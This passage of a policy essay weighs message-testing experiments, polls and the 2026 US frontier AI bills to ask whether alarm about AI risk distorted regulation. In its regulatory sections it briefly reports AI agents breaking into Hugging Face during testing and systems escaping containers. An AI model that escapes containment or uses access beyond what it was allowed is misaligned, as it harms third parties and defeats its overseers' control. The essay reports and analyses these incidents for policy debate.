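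Whether people think they can act also depends on whether they imagine acting alone. In an article from the London School of Economics, the researcher Shreedhar describes "a real anxiety" that individual steps such as changing light bulbs are futile, and wants to encourage people to act with others. People also have no reason to campaign against a harm that seems inevitable. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends that people who communicate about AI move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how AI could be designed to serve the public.

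### Which dangers make people want to act

Two organisations have compared extinction with other dangers as a way of mobilising the public, and both found it the weakest.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and rarely as the least.

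Concerns about jobs ranked first on average, and concerns about children also ranked high. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

This method ranks messages well, but it can't show how well any of them work. One of the 18 messages would come last whether all of them or none of them would persuade people to write to their representative. Respondents also compared messages side by side, whereas people usually see a warning in the news on its own. And when people choose a message as compelling, that doesn't mean they will act on it. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

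The second test was a randomised, preregistered trial run in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes the trial, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. The lab measured how willing people were to act and placed the harms on an index.

| Harm from AI | Willingness to act, index score |
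|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

*Selected harms from Social Change Lab's trial, as reported in the LessWrong essay*

The top item scores exactly 100, which suggests that the index is relative. If so, the score of 14 for extinction doesn't mean that 14 percent of people would act, and the gap in actual willingness could be much smaller than the gap in scores. The trial also included a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter of participants had signed by the end. Signing a petition is better evidence of action than a stated intention, but the figure covers all participants, whichever harm they had read about.

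Messages about extinction had similar results in the two tests, but messages about jobs came first in the American test and did only moderately well in the British one. This may be because the countries differ, or because Americans judged how compelling the messages sounded while British participants were asked about action. The second explanation would fit what the American focus groups said about retraining. The American test also had no environmental messages, so it can't show whether they would have beaten those about jobs.

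According to the LessWrong essay, anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. If so, frightening people may help campaigners less than making them angry at somebody, and extinction caused by a future machine has no obvious culprit. But the lab only assigned what people read, so their anger may not have caused them to act. People who are easily angered by companies may also be more willing to sign petitions, regardless of what they have just read.

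Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weak effect of messages about extinction partly by *terror management theory*, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive and more attached to what they already believe. They acknowledge having no direct evidence that this happens with AI. The theory is also in some doubt, because Many Labs 4, a joint project by many laboratories, failed to reproduce one of its classic experiments.

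Vividness may be a simpler explanation. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about a risk from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories about identifiable victims did so more than stories built on statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. If vividness is what matters, a well-told story about a single break-in by an AI agent might raise more concern than a general warning about human extinction, which has no individual victim to describe.

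The history of nuclear weapons suggests that danger on such a scale can still move people. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion. But they argue that the danger was already real to its audience, who had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many of whom remembered the Second World War. The same reasoning implies that attitudes to AI could change as people learn of more incidents. Both message tests took place before the public heard about the break-ins of summer 2026.

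Turnout at protests is weaker evidence. The LessWrong essay contrasts about 300 people at a London march in February 2026, the largest that the campaign group PauseAI had held, with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in a small town in Pennsylvania. These numbers aren't comparable, because marching takes most of a day and signing a petition takes a minute. The march also wasn't only about extinction. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's own account, describes it as a joint event with Pull the Plug, which campaigns on AI's existing harms, and says the two groups were represented in equal numbers, so the two concerns were not competing at that march.

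The organisations behind these tests want to influence policy. The Seismic Foundation, which employs two of the American test's four authors, wants the public to demand stronger safeguards and had already published research recommending that campaigners start from everyday concerns. Social Change Lab wrote in its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that it wanted to produce evidence AI safety campaigners could use immediately. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), it named anger as the most obvious ingredient of a successful movement, well before its trial found the same thing. The lab's founder used to work with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and environmental harm came top.

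This doesn't mean the results are wrong. Randomisation and preregistration limit how much researchers' hopes can affect a trial, and Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction seriously themselves, so they had no obvious wish to see messages about it fail. Still, independent researchers should repeat both tests before anyone relies on the exact rankings. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and the Dutch survey, by contrast, are academic work.

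### How the alternatives change support for regulation

People are more willing to support a rule than to act, because agreeing with a pollster takes little effort. Their support also depends heavily on the options the pollster offers. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation of advanced AI, reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The survey ran on 10 and 11 June 2026 and had a margin of error of 4.2 points.

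The survey measured support for federal oversight in eight ways, with results ranging from 59 to 78 percent. Support was highest when people chose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, and lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models. Those are different policies, so the 19-point range reflects both the policy and the wording of the question.

Changing only the alternative can make as large a difference. Respondents had to choose one option from each of these pairs:

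| Option A | Option B | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards | Ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful systems | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Local data centre with safeguards | Local data centre without them | 73% | 6% |
| Local data centre with safeguards | Ban on the data centre | 47% | 38% |

*From the AI Policy Institute. The remaining respondents chose neither option.*

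Support for a ban on more powerful AI systems was 63 percent when the alternative was no rules and 21 percent when the alternative was mandatory standards. The institute calls the ban temporary in one case and outright in the other, which may explain part of the gap. The data centre question is a cleaner comparison because the ban's wording stayed the same. Support for that ban was 57 percent when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules and 38 percent when the alternative came with safeguards.

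Support for banning more powerful AI was as low as a fifth of Americans or as high as a majority, depending on the alternatives people were given. Campaigners on either side could quote the figure that suits them and leave out those alternatives. The finding that few voters want no regulation is more stable. That option lost every time, and never got more than 17 percent in the pairs above.

Other figures in the survey probably overstate support. 86 percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82 percent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. People without a firm opinion tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, and neither statement mentioned a downside. The answers might be different if the off switch made AI services more expensive.

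The survey also can't show whether fear increases support for regulation. It described mandatory standards as a way to prevent AI from creating biological weapons or evading human control, so everyone who considered the standards also read about an extreme danger. If half the respondents had seen the same proposal without mention of those dangers, the difference in support between the two halves would have measured the effect of the frightening words.

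## Whether alarm has distorted AI regulation

Claims that alarm has distorted AI regulation have to rest on the content of laws and bills and on the order of events. Experiments can measure how frightening messages about AI change what people say they believe, but nobody can run such an experiment on Congress.

### What counts as distortion

Alarm distorts a policy if it leads to a different policy from the one that accurate information would have produced, so showing that alarm changed a policy isn't enough to show that it distorted it. Suppose a legislature spends 90 percent of its AI safety budget on fraud and 10 percent on testing advanced models, but would spend 60 percent and 40 percent if it were well informed. After a month of frightening headlines, it switches to 50 and 50. The headlines moved 40 percent of the budget, but they also brought the split closer to the well-informed one.

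In practice nobody knows the right split. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten may call a strict law overdue, while someone who puts it near zero will call the same law a product of panic. Still, researchers can test some claims about distortion without settling how dangerous AI is.

Critics say alarm distorts AI regulation in four ways: it diverts lawmakers from present harms, leads them to aim rules at the wrong target, favours large firms, and provokes a backlash that discredits all regulation. Some of these claims conflict. For example, large firms can't benefit from a law that a backlash has stopped from passing. Critics made all four claims after one researcher's resignation in September 2026.

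### From the June draft to the December bills

Congress was already working on *frontier models*, the most advanced AI systems, before the summer's incidents. By 4 June, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had drafted a bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and his co-sponsors introduced on 23 July. It would make the largest developers assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

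That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Other developers disclosed similar break-ins over the following weeks.

Jacob Coxon posted his resignation from Anthropic in the second week of September, writing that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His thread had more than 115 million views by 9 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, and later passed 150 million. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received his shares, though he still had a stake in OpenAI, his previous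 employer. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead to cut corners.

Within about two days, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a British Labour MP had proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the next week. Two days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, according to *U.S. "AI Doomsday* (Zhou, 2026).

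Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by 14 September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Committees approved 11 of them over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists were far too credulous. He says they hardly questioned where the claims came from and assumed that people who build AI must know best. He describes an interview on the BBC's Newsnight in which the presenter could only reply "Wow. Oh my god" after Geoffrey Hinton called a greater than 10 percent risk of extinction "not unreasonable".

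Other journalists quickly objected. Fortune (2026) pointed out on 10 September that Coxon gave no example of managers ignoring a warning sign and proposed no legislation. It quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". A week later Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, called anxiety about AI rational but the conversation of the previous ten days "absurd and irresponsible". This sceptical coverage may have reached far fewer people than the thread did.

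In October the press published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and in November the Democrats won control of both houses. By early December there were three serious proposals on frontier models: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the last two the most comprehensive so far.

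### Why the sequence can't separate coverage from incidents

The bills became stronger after both the break-ins and the coverage of Coxon's thread. The two causes are hard to separate, because Coxon himself told Axios that the summer's incidents made the danger evident. Advocacy groups that wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September asking for binding standards also cited both the incidents and whistleblowers' accounts.

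Earlier resignations offer a rough comparison. Jan Leike made much the same complaint when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", and his warning reached about a million people in two days. The message was nearly the same each time, so circumstances probably explain much of the difference in reach.

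Lichtenberg emphasizes another new circumstance, opposition to data centres, which became a majority view in February and March 2026, mostly before the break-ins. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 percent of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices. Politicians of both parties therefore had a reason to be tough on AI companies whether or not they feared extinction.

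Lichtenberg also suggests an *availability cascade*, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the process by which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the thread's huge audience is not evidence that Coxon was right or that he was wrong.

The same problem arises with older technologies. Capelouto (2026), in *Fears about technology causing extinction are not unprecedented*, finds parallels in newspaper archives between the debates about nuclear power and AI, though he sees limits to the analogy. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, opened in American cinemas on 16 March 1979, 12 days before the accident at Three Mile Island began. Measuring the film's effect on nuclear policy requires separating it from the effect of the accident, which made the film look prophetic.

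Researchers can sometimes separate an event's effects from those of its coverage when unrelated news crowds it out. The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg did this in 2007 with about 5,000 natural disasters. They found that the United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. This is good evidence that coverage can change what a government does. But the method requires many similar events, and the AI break-ins of 2026 are far too few.

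### Diversion from present harms

Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warns that blindly believing people who say AI could kill everyone means missing real risks, such as economic or social upheaval. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* had suggested in 2023 that this could happen because institutions have limited attention and people take cues from one another about what deserves it. The argument is more plausible for legislatures than for newspaper readers, because time a legislature spends debating one bill can't be used for another.

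Talk of extinction does not seem to have crowded out attention to present harms in the main AI laws of 2025. If it had, there would be few recent laws on deepfakes, children's chatbots and automated decisions, and many on frontier models.

| Subject | Law or rule | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | Platforms must remove a reported image within 48 hours |
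| Children's chatbots | California's SB 243, October 2025 | Companion chatbots must have a procedure for talk of suicide and remind children to take breaks |
| Automated decisions | California's privacy rules, September 2025 | Businesses must tell people before software makes certain important decisions about them |
| Frontier models | California's SB 53, September 2025 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
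| Frontier models | New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Large developers must have safety plans and report serious incidents |

Several of these laws began to affect companies in 2026. California's laws on chatbots and frontier models took effect on 1 January, and platforms had until May to comply with the federal rules on removing images. Illinois has since adopted frontier legislation too. Congress has passed no comparable law on frontier models. It acted first on a present harm with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the House approved by 409 votes to 2.

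Other decisions fit the diversion claim more closely, but ordinary industry opposition explains them better than fear of extinction does. In October 2025, two weeks after signing the frontier law, California's governor vetoed a bill to limit the use of software in disciplining and firing workers. He also vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots, and said that both bills were too broad. Colorado had already postponed its law on discrimination by automated systems until June 2026, and the argument there was largely about the cost to businesses.

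The evidence from the first wave of alarm, in 2023, is similar. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. After adjusting for interest in AI generally, greater interest in existential risk in Google searches was associated with slightly less interest in AI and copyright but slightly more interest in the league. The best evidence that alarm drew attention away from other harms is that three of the four discussions about risks at that November's summit in Britain covered subjects related to extinction. The organizers said that other international and national bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

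Alarm could still divert Congress from other harms after September 2026. All three leading December proposals are about frontier models, and the bills that committees approved in the summer still need time on the floor. If Congress spends 2027 on frontier models while finished bills on other harms expire, Albergotti's warning will seem more justified than it does now.

### Rules aimed at the wrong target

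A legislature might regulate the wrong thing even if it had time to address every danger. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that there is no single "AI" to regulate, only tools with particular uses in medicine, commerce, communications or defence. A faulty diagnostic program and a fake video need different rules, and regulators who already know each field should write them. Lind therefore prefers existing law, with some changes, to a new system of rules for AI as a whole.

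Lind cites both President Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, in support. Trump wrote on 19 September that the government could look for wrongdoing with "our already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". Khan wrote that talk of new legal regimes shouldn't distract from the fact that existing laws have no exemption for AI. But she also said that the government should pursue new efforts alongside enforcement, so she agrees with Lind less than he suggests.

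The lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick blames the press more directly. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), he calls science-fiction scenarios "primarily a vessel for fear" and says they don't point to realistic changes in policy. He is not sympathetic to the industry, and brought some of the first copyright lawsuits against AI companies. He also accepts that AI systems are already hacking their way out of containers, which is one part of the usual scenario.

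That concession matters because existing law handles such cases poorly. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before the company had sold anything to a hospital or a bank, so no medical or banking regulator was involved. The main American law against hacking applies to people who gain access intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but only after the damage was done. The SAFE AI Act, a direct response to that summer's break-in, would instead make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

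Incident reports and outside audits would also be useful even if AI never threatened anyone's life. Another part of the SAFE AI Act would let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and this provision depends most on the extreme warnings. According to Hashim and colleagues, the agency could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A break-in at one company hardly justifies such a power on its own. The power makes sense only if AI systems that improve their successors could soon get beyond anyone's control, and people who reject that forecast can reasonably call the rule misdirected.

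### Rules that favour large firms

Regulation can also help the companies it is supposed to restrain, which is known as regulatory capture. In 2023 Lazar and colleagues warned that the industry leaders who had signed the extinction statement were proposing rules that would "further cement their power". They compared these leaders to people who want both to profit from bringing others fire and to be trusted as the firefighters.

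Rules can favor large firms by costing every firm the same amount. If an audit costs $5 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05 percent of that revenue on it, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue spends 25 percent. The start-up may give up, leaving the larger firm with less competition.

*The 'AI Fear Arbitrage', and Who Profits from the Panic* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes a new version of the argument, which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made in The New York Times in December 2026. On 30 November a rumour spread that unreleased research had cracked RSA, the encryption behind much of online banking, and people online told one another to fill water jugs and print their documents. That morning Amodei called for more regulation of frontier AI, and Anthropic's stock jumped. The company published its paper that evening, and the rumour turned out to be wrong.

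Tufekci concludes that AI companies profit from panics, though Parekh leans towards the opposite view. One rise in a share price isn't enough to show who is right, because investors may have expected rules that only the biggest firms could afford to comply with, or they may have thought that a company able to break RSA must have very good models.

The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress is a better test because it shows what a company that often warns of catastrophe would put into law. Politico published the draft on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes what safety groups disliked about it.

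Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft required outside evaluators to examine companies' models for catastrophic risk. But it set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

To block a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court that the model was dangerous. The court would have given no special weight to the department's or the evaluators' views. It would also have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the safety group Encode noted that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking the model. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier models and stopped state courts from suspending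 a model because of catastrophic risk.

| Proposal | Who evaluates models | How the government can stop a dangerous model | Stronger state laws on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | By persuading a federal court | Overrides them |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations | Through a new federal regulator | Leaves them in force |
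| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | By refusing approval before release | Leaves them in force |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside companies | By order of the Commerce Secretary | Leaves them in force |

*Compiled from Hashim and Hashim and colleagues*

The draft supports the suspicion that a company can warn about AI's dangers and still ask for rules that suit it. But the rules would have suited Anthropic mainly by making it hard for the government to act against a model, rather than by burdening smaller rivals. Self-certified audits might even be cheap enough for a start-up. Hashim also considers parts of the draft better than the original FRONTIER Act, including those on company security and on models that escape containment.

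Anthropic may have had another motive. The government had already taken action against the company, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic worried more about rules being enforced against itself than about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

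Alarm seems to have made the draft harder to pass. Hashim writes that AI safety was a much smaller political issue when the FRONTIER Act appeared, and that a weaker bill was harder to excuse after the summer's incidents. Six weeks after the leak, all three main proposals left stronger state laws in place. They aren't law yet, and companies will have many chances to weaken them, but so far public fear has not produced the rules Anthropic asked for.

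### A backlash against all regulation

Warnings that sound absurd could discredit sensible rules along with extreme ones. Sharp's complaint about the September debate is relevant because Sharp thinks anxiety about AI is reasonable. A voter who doesn't believe a warning that everyone may be dead by 2030 may also stop listening to the case for audits.

Some powerful people dismissed the warnings altogether. Siegel (2026) gives examples in *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation*. Elon Musk called Coxon's post a psy-op, meaning a covert campaign to manipulate opinion. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, argued that China's lack of similar "doomer" groups was a sign that somebody had manufactured the American campaign. This argument is weak because the Chinese government restricts independent campaigning of all kinds.

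Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticized the people who might carry out the rules. It compared safety evaluators such as METR, one of the organizations that examined the Hugging Face break-in, to a "censorship industry" that it says grew up around social media. If that comparison catches on, conservatives may come to see technical audits as partisan.

These reactions show hostility to the warnings, but not that the warnings changed anyone's mind about regulation. Musk and Sacks had their own reasons to dislike the campaign. The hostility also didn't stop the government from acting. By early December the White House had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, was backing the SAFE AI Act.

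A backlash could still come, particularly after false alarms. Someone who filled water jugs because of the RSA rumour may be slower to respond to the next warning. The title of Tufekci's essay, *The Fake A.I. Freakout We Fall for Every Time*, suggests that some people have already lost patience.

### Covert campaigns

Foreign governments and their supporters can distort a debate by posing as participants. In June 2026 OpenAI said it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* reports that one group, which it named "Data Center Bandwagon", produced comments and images claiming that data centres were raising families' electricity bills. According to OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026), the operators wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in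 the voices of Americans from various backgrounds.

The campaign used claims that happened to be true, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026), and mainly deceived people about who was speaking. Someone who reads a true statement about electricity prices from a fake neighbour learns something accurate but may overestimate how many neighbours are angry.

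According to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), the campaigns did not appear to have been effective. OpenAI, which needs data centres, had no obvious reason to play down a foreign campaign against them. Americans also had their own reasons to object to data centres. By one count that Lichtenberg cites, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026.

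Propaganda that fails to persuade can still do harm. Researchers at Clemson University tracked a Russian campaign's false stories about Ukraine's president as they spread through social media and into Google searches. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), an interview with two of them, describes the aim of such campaigns as changing what people talk about rather than what they believe. No comparable measurement exists for the data-centre posts. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) also treats it as an open question whether AI-assisted campaigns change public opinion, even though AI can make them larger and better.

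Accusations of foreign influence may have distorted the debate more than the posts themselves did. In late August Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the argument about data centres "a documented psyop". Trump said in September that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. An official who believes this has an excuse to ignore constituents who are worried about their bills. The campaign OpenAI described was about data centres, so it is not evidence that China was behind warnings about extinction.

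### Neglect without alarm

Those who defend alarm say that calmer coverage would have left serious dangers unregulated. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the historian Rutger Bregman (2026) defends alarm by comparing experts' track records. He thinks that for a decade AI sceptics have sounded reasonable but kept being wrong, and that people who warned of catastrophe have kept being right even though their claims seemed insane. He used to side with the sceptics, and he thought that young researchers working on rogue AI were wasting their talent.

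Bregman is right that many confident sceptics badly underestimated AI. The people he now trusts have mostly been right about how capable AI would become, but that only partly supports their views on whether it will cause a catastrophe. Someone can expect very capable systems and still think that people will manage to control them.

Other industries provide better evidence that governments neglect a danger until something frightens them. A bill to strengthen American drug regulation had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In 1937 a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. Congress passed the law the following year, requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Here too, the deaths and the outrage occurred together, but the bill probably would not have passed in 1938 if nobody had heard about the deaths.

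The history of AI bills supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate later removed the measure 99 to 1. The June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws for three years. By December none of the main frontier bills overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. They also say politicians had moved from vague statements about needing to do something to concrete text.

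But California and New York had already passed frontier AI laws before the alarm of September, and Trahan and Obernolte had written their draft before the summer's break-ins. Alarm may therefore have strengthened the federal proposals without prompting them. It hasn't yet produced a federal law.

### The missing quadrant

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology. Their paper with Rishi Bommasani, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), describes another way that policy can go wrong. It sorts views of AI by whether they take seriously how much AI could transform the world, and whether they take seriously the *bottlenecks*, such as laws, professional habits and slow organizations, that stand between a capable system and its effects.

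People who see AI's potential but ignore the bottlenecks expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Many heads of AI companies think this way, and so do some of the industry's harshest critics, who therefore focus on slowing AI down. Others see only the bottlenecks and try to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues say that this can provide useful time but can also block progress, as when cities resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

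Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the remaining quadrant, which takes both questions seriously. In medicine, for example, one side says that AI will soon cure nearly every disease, and the other replies that clinical trials take years. They accept the second point but also want to ask how to make trials faster. For safety, they favour many kinds of defence, of which aligning AI models is only one. They regard *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected.

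On this view, alarm is harmful because it narrows the range of solutions. A public that fears one runaway system will ask the government to test, slow or ban such systems, and the three December proposals do focus on evaluating models and blocking dangerous ones. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a country that relies on blocking them will be badly prepared for the ones it can't block.

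Their essay announces a new research organization built around this outlook, so they have an interest in showing that others have neglected it. The argument also depends on how much time institutions have to adapt, which usually takes years. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they say AI agents can't yet do open-ended research. They base this partly on their first tests, in which expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If agents overcome that limit soon, institutions may become resilient too late unless something also slows the models' progress.

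Alarm can also promote resilience. In early December America's National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Replacing old encryption protects banks and hospitals whether the attacker is a person or an AI, and doesn't require anyone to control the model that exposed the weakness. It can also take years, so organizations need to start before an attack proves the danger is real.
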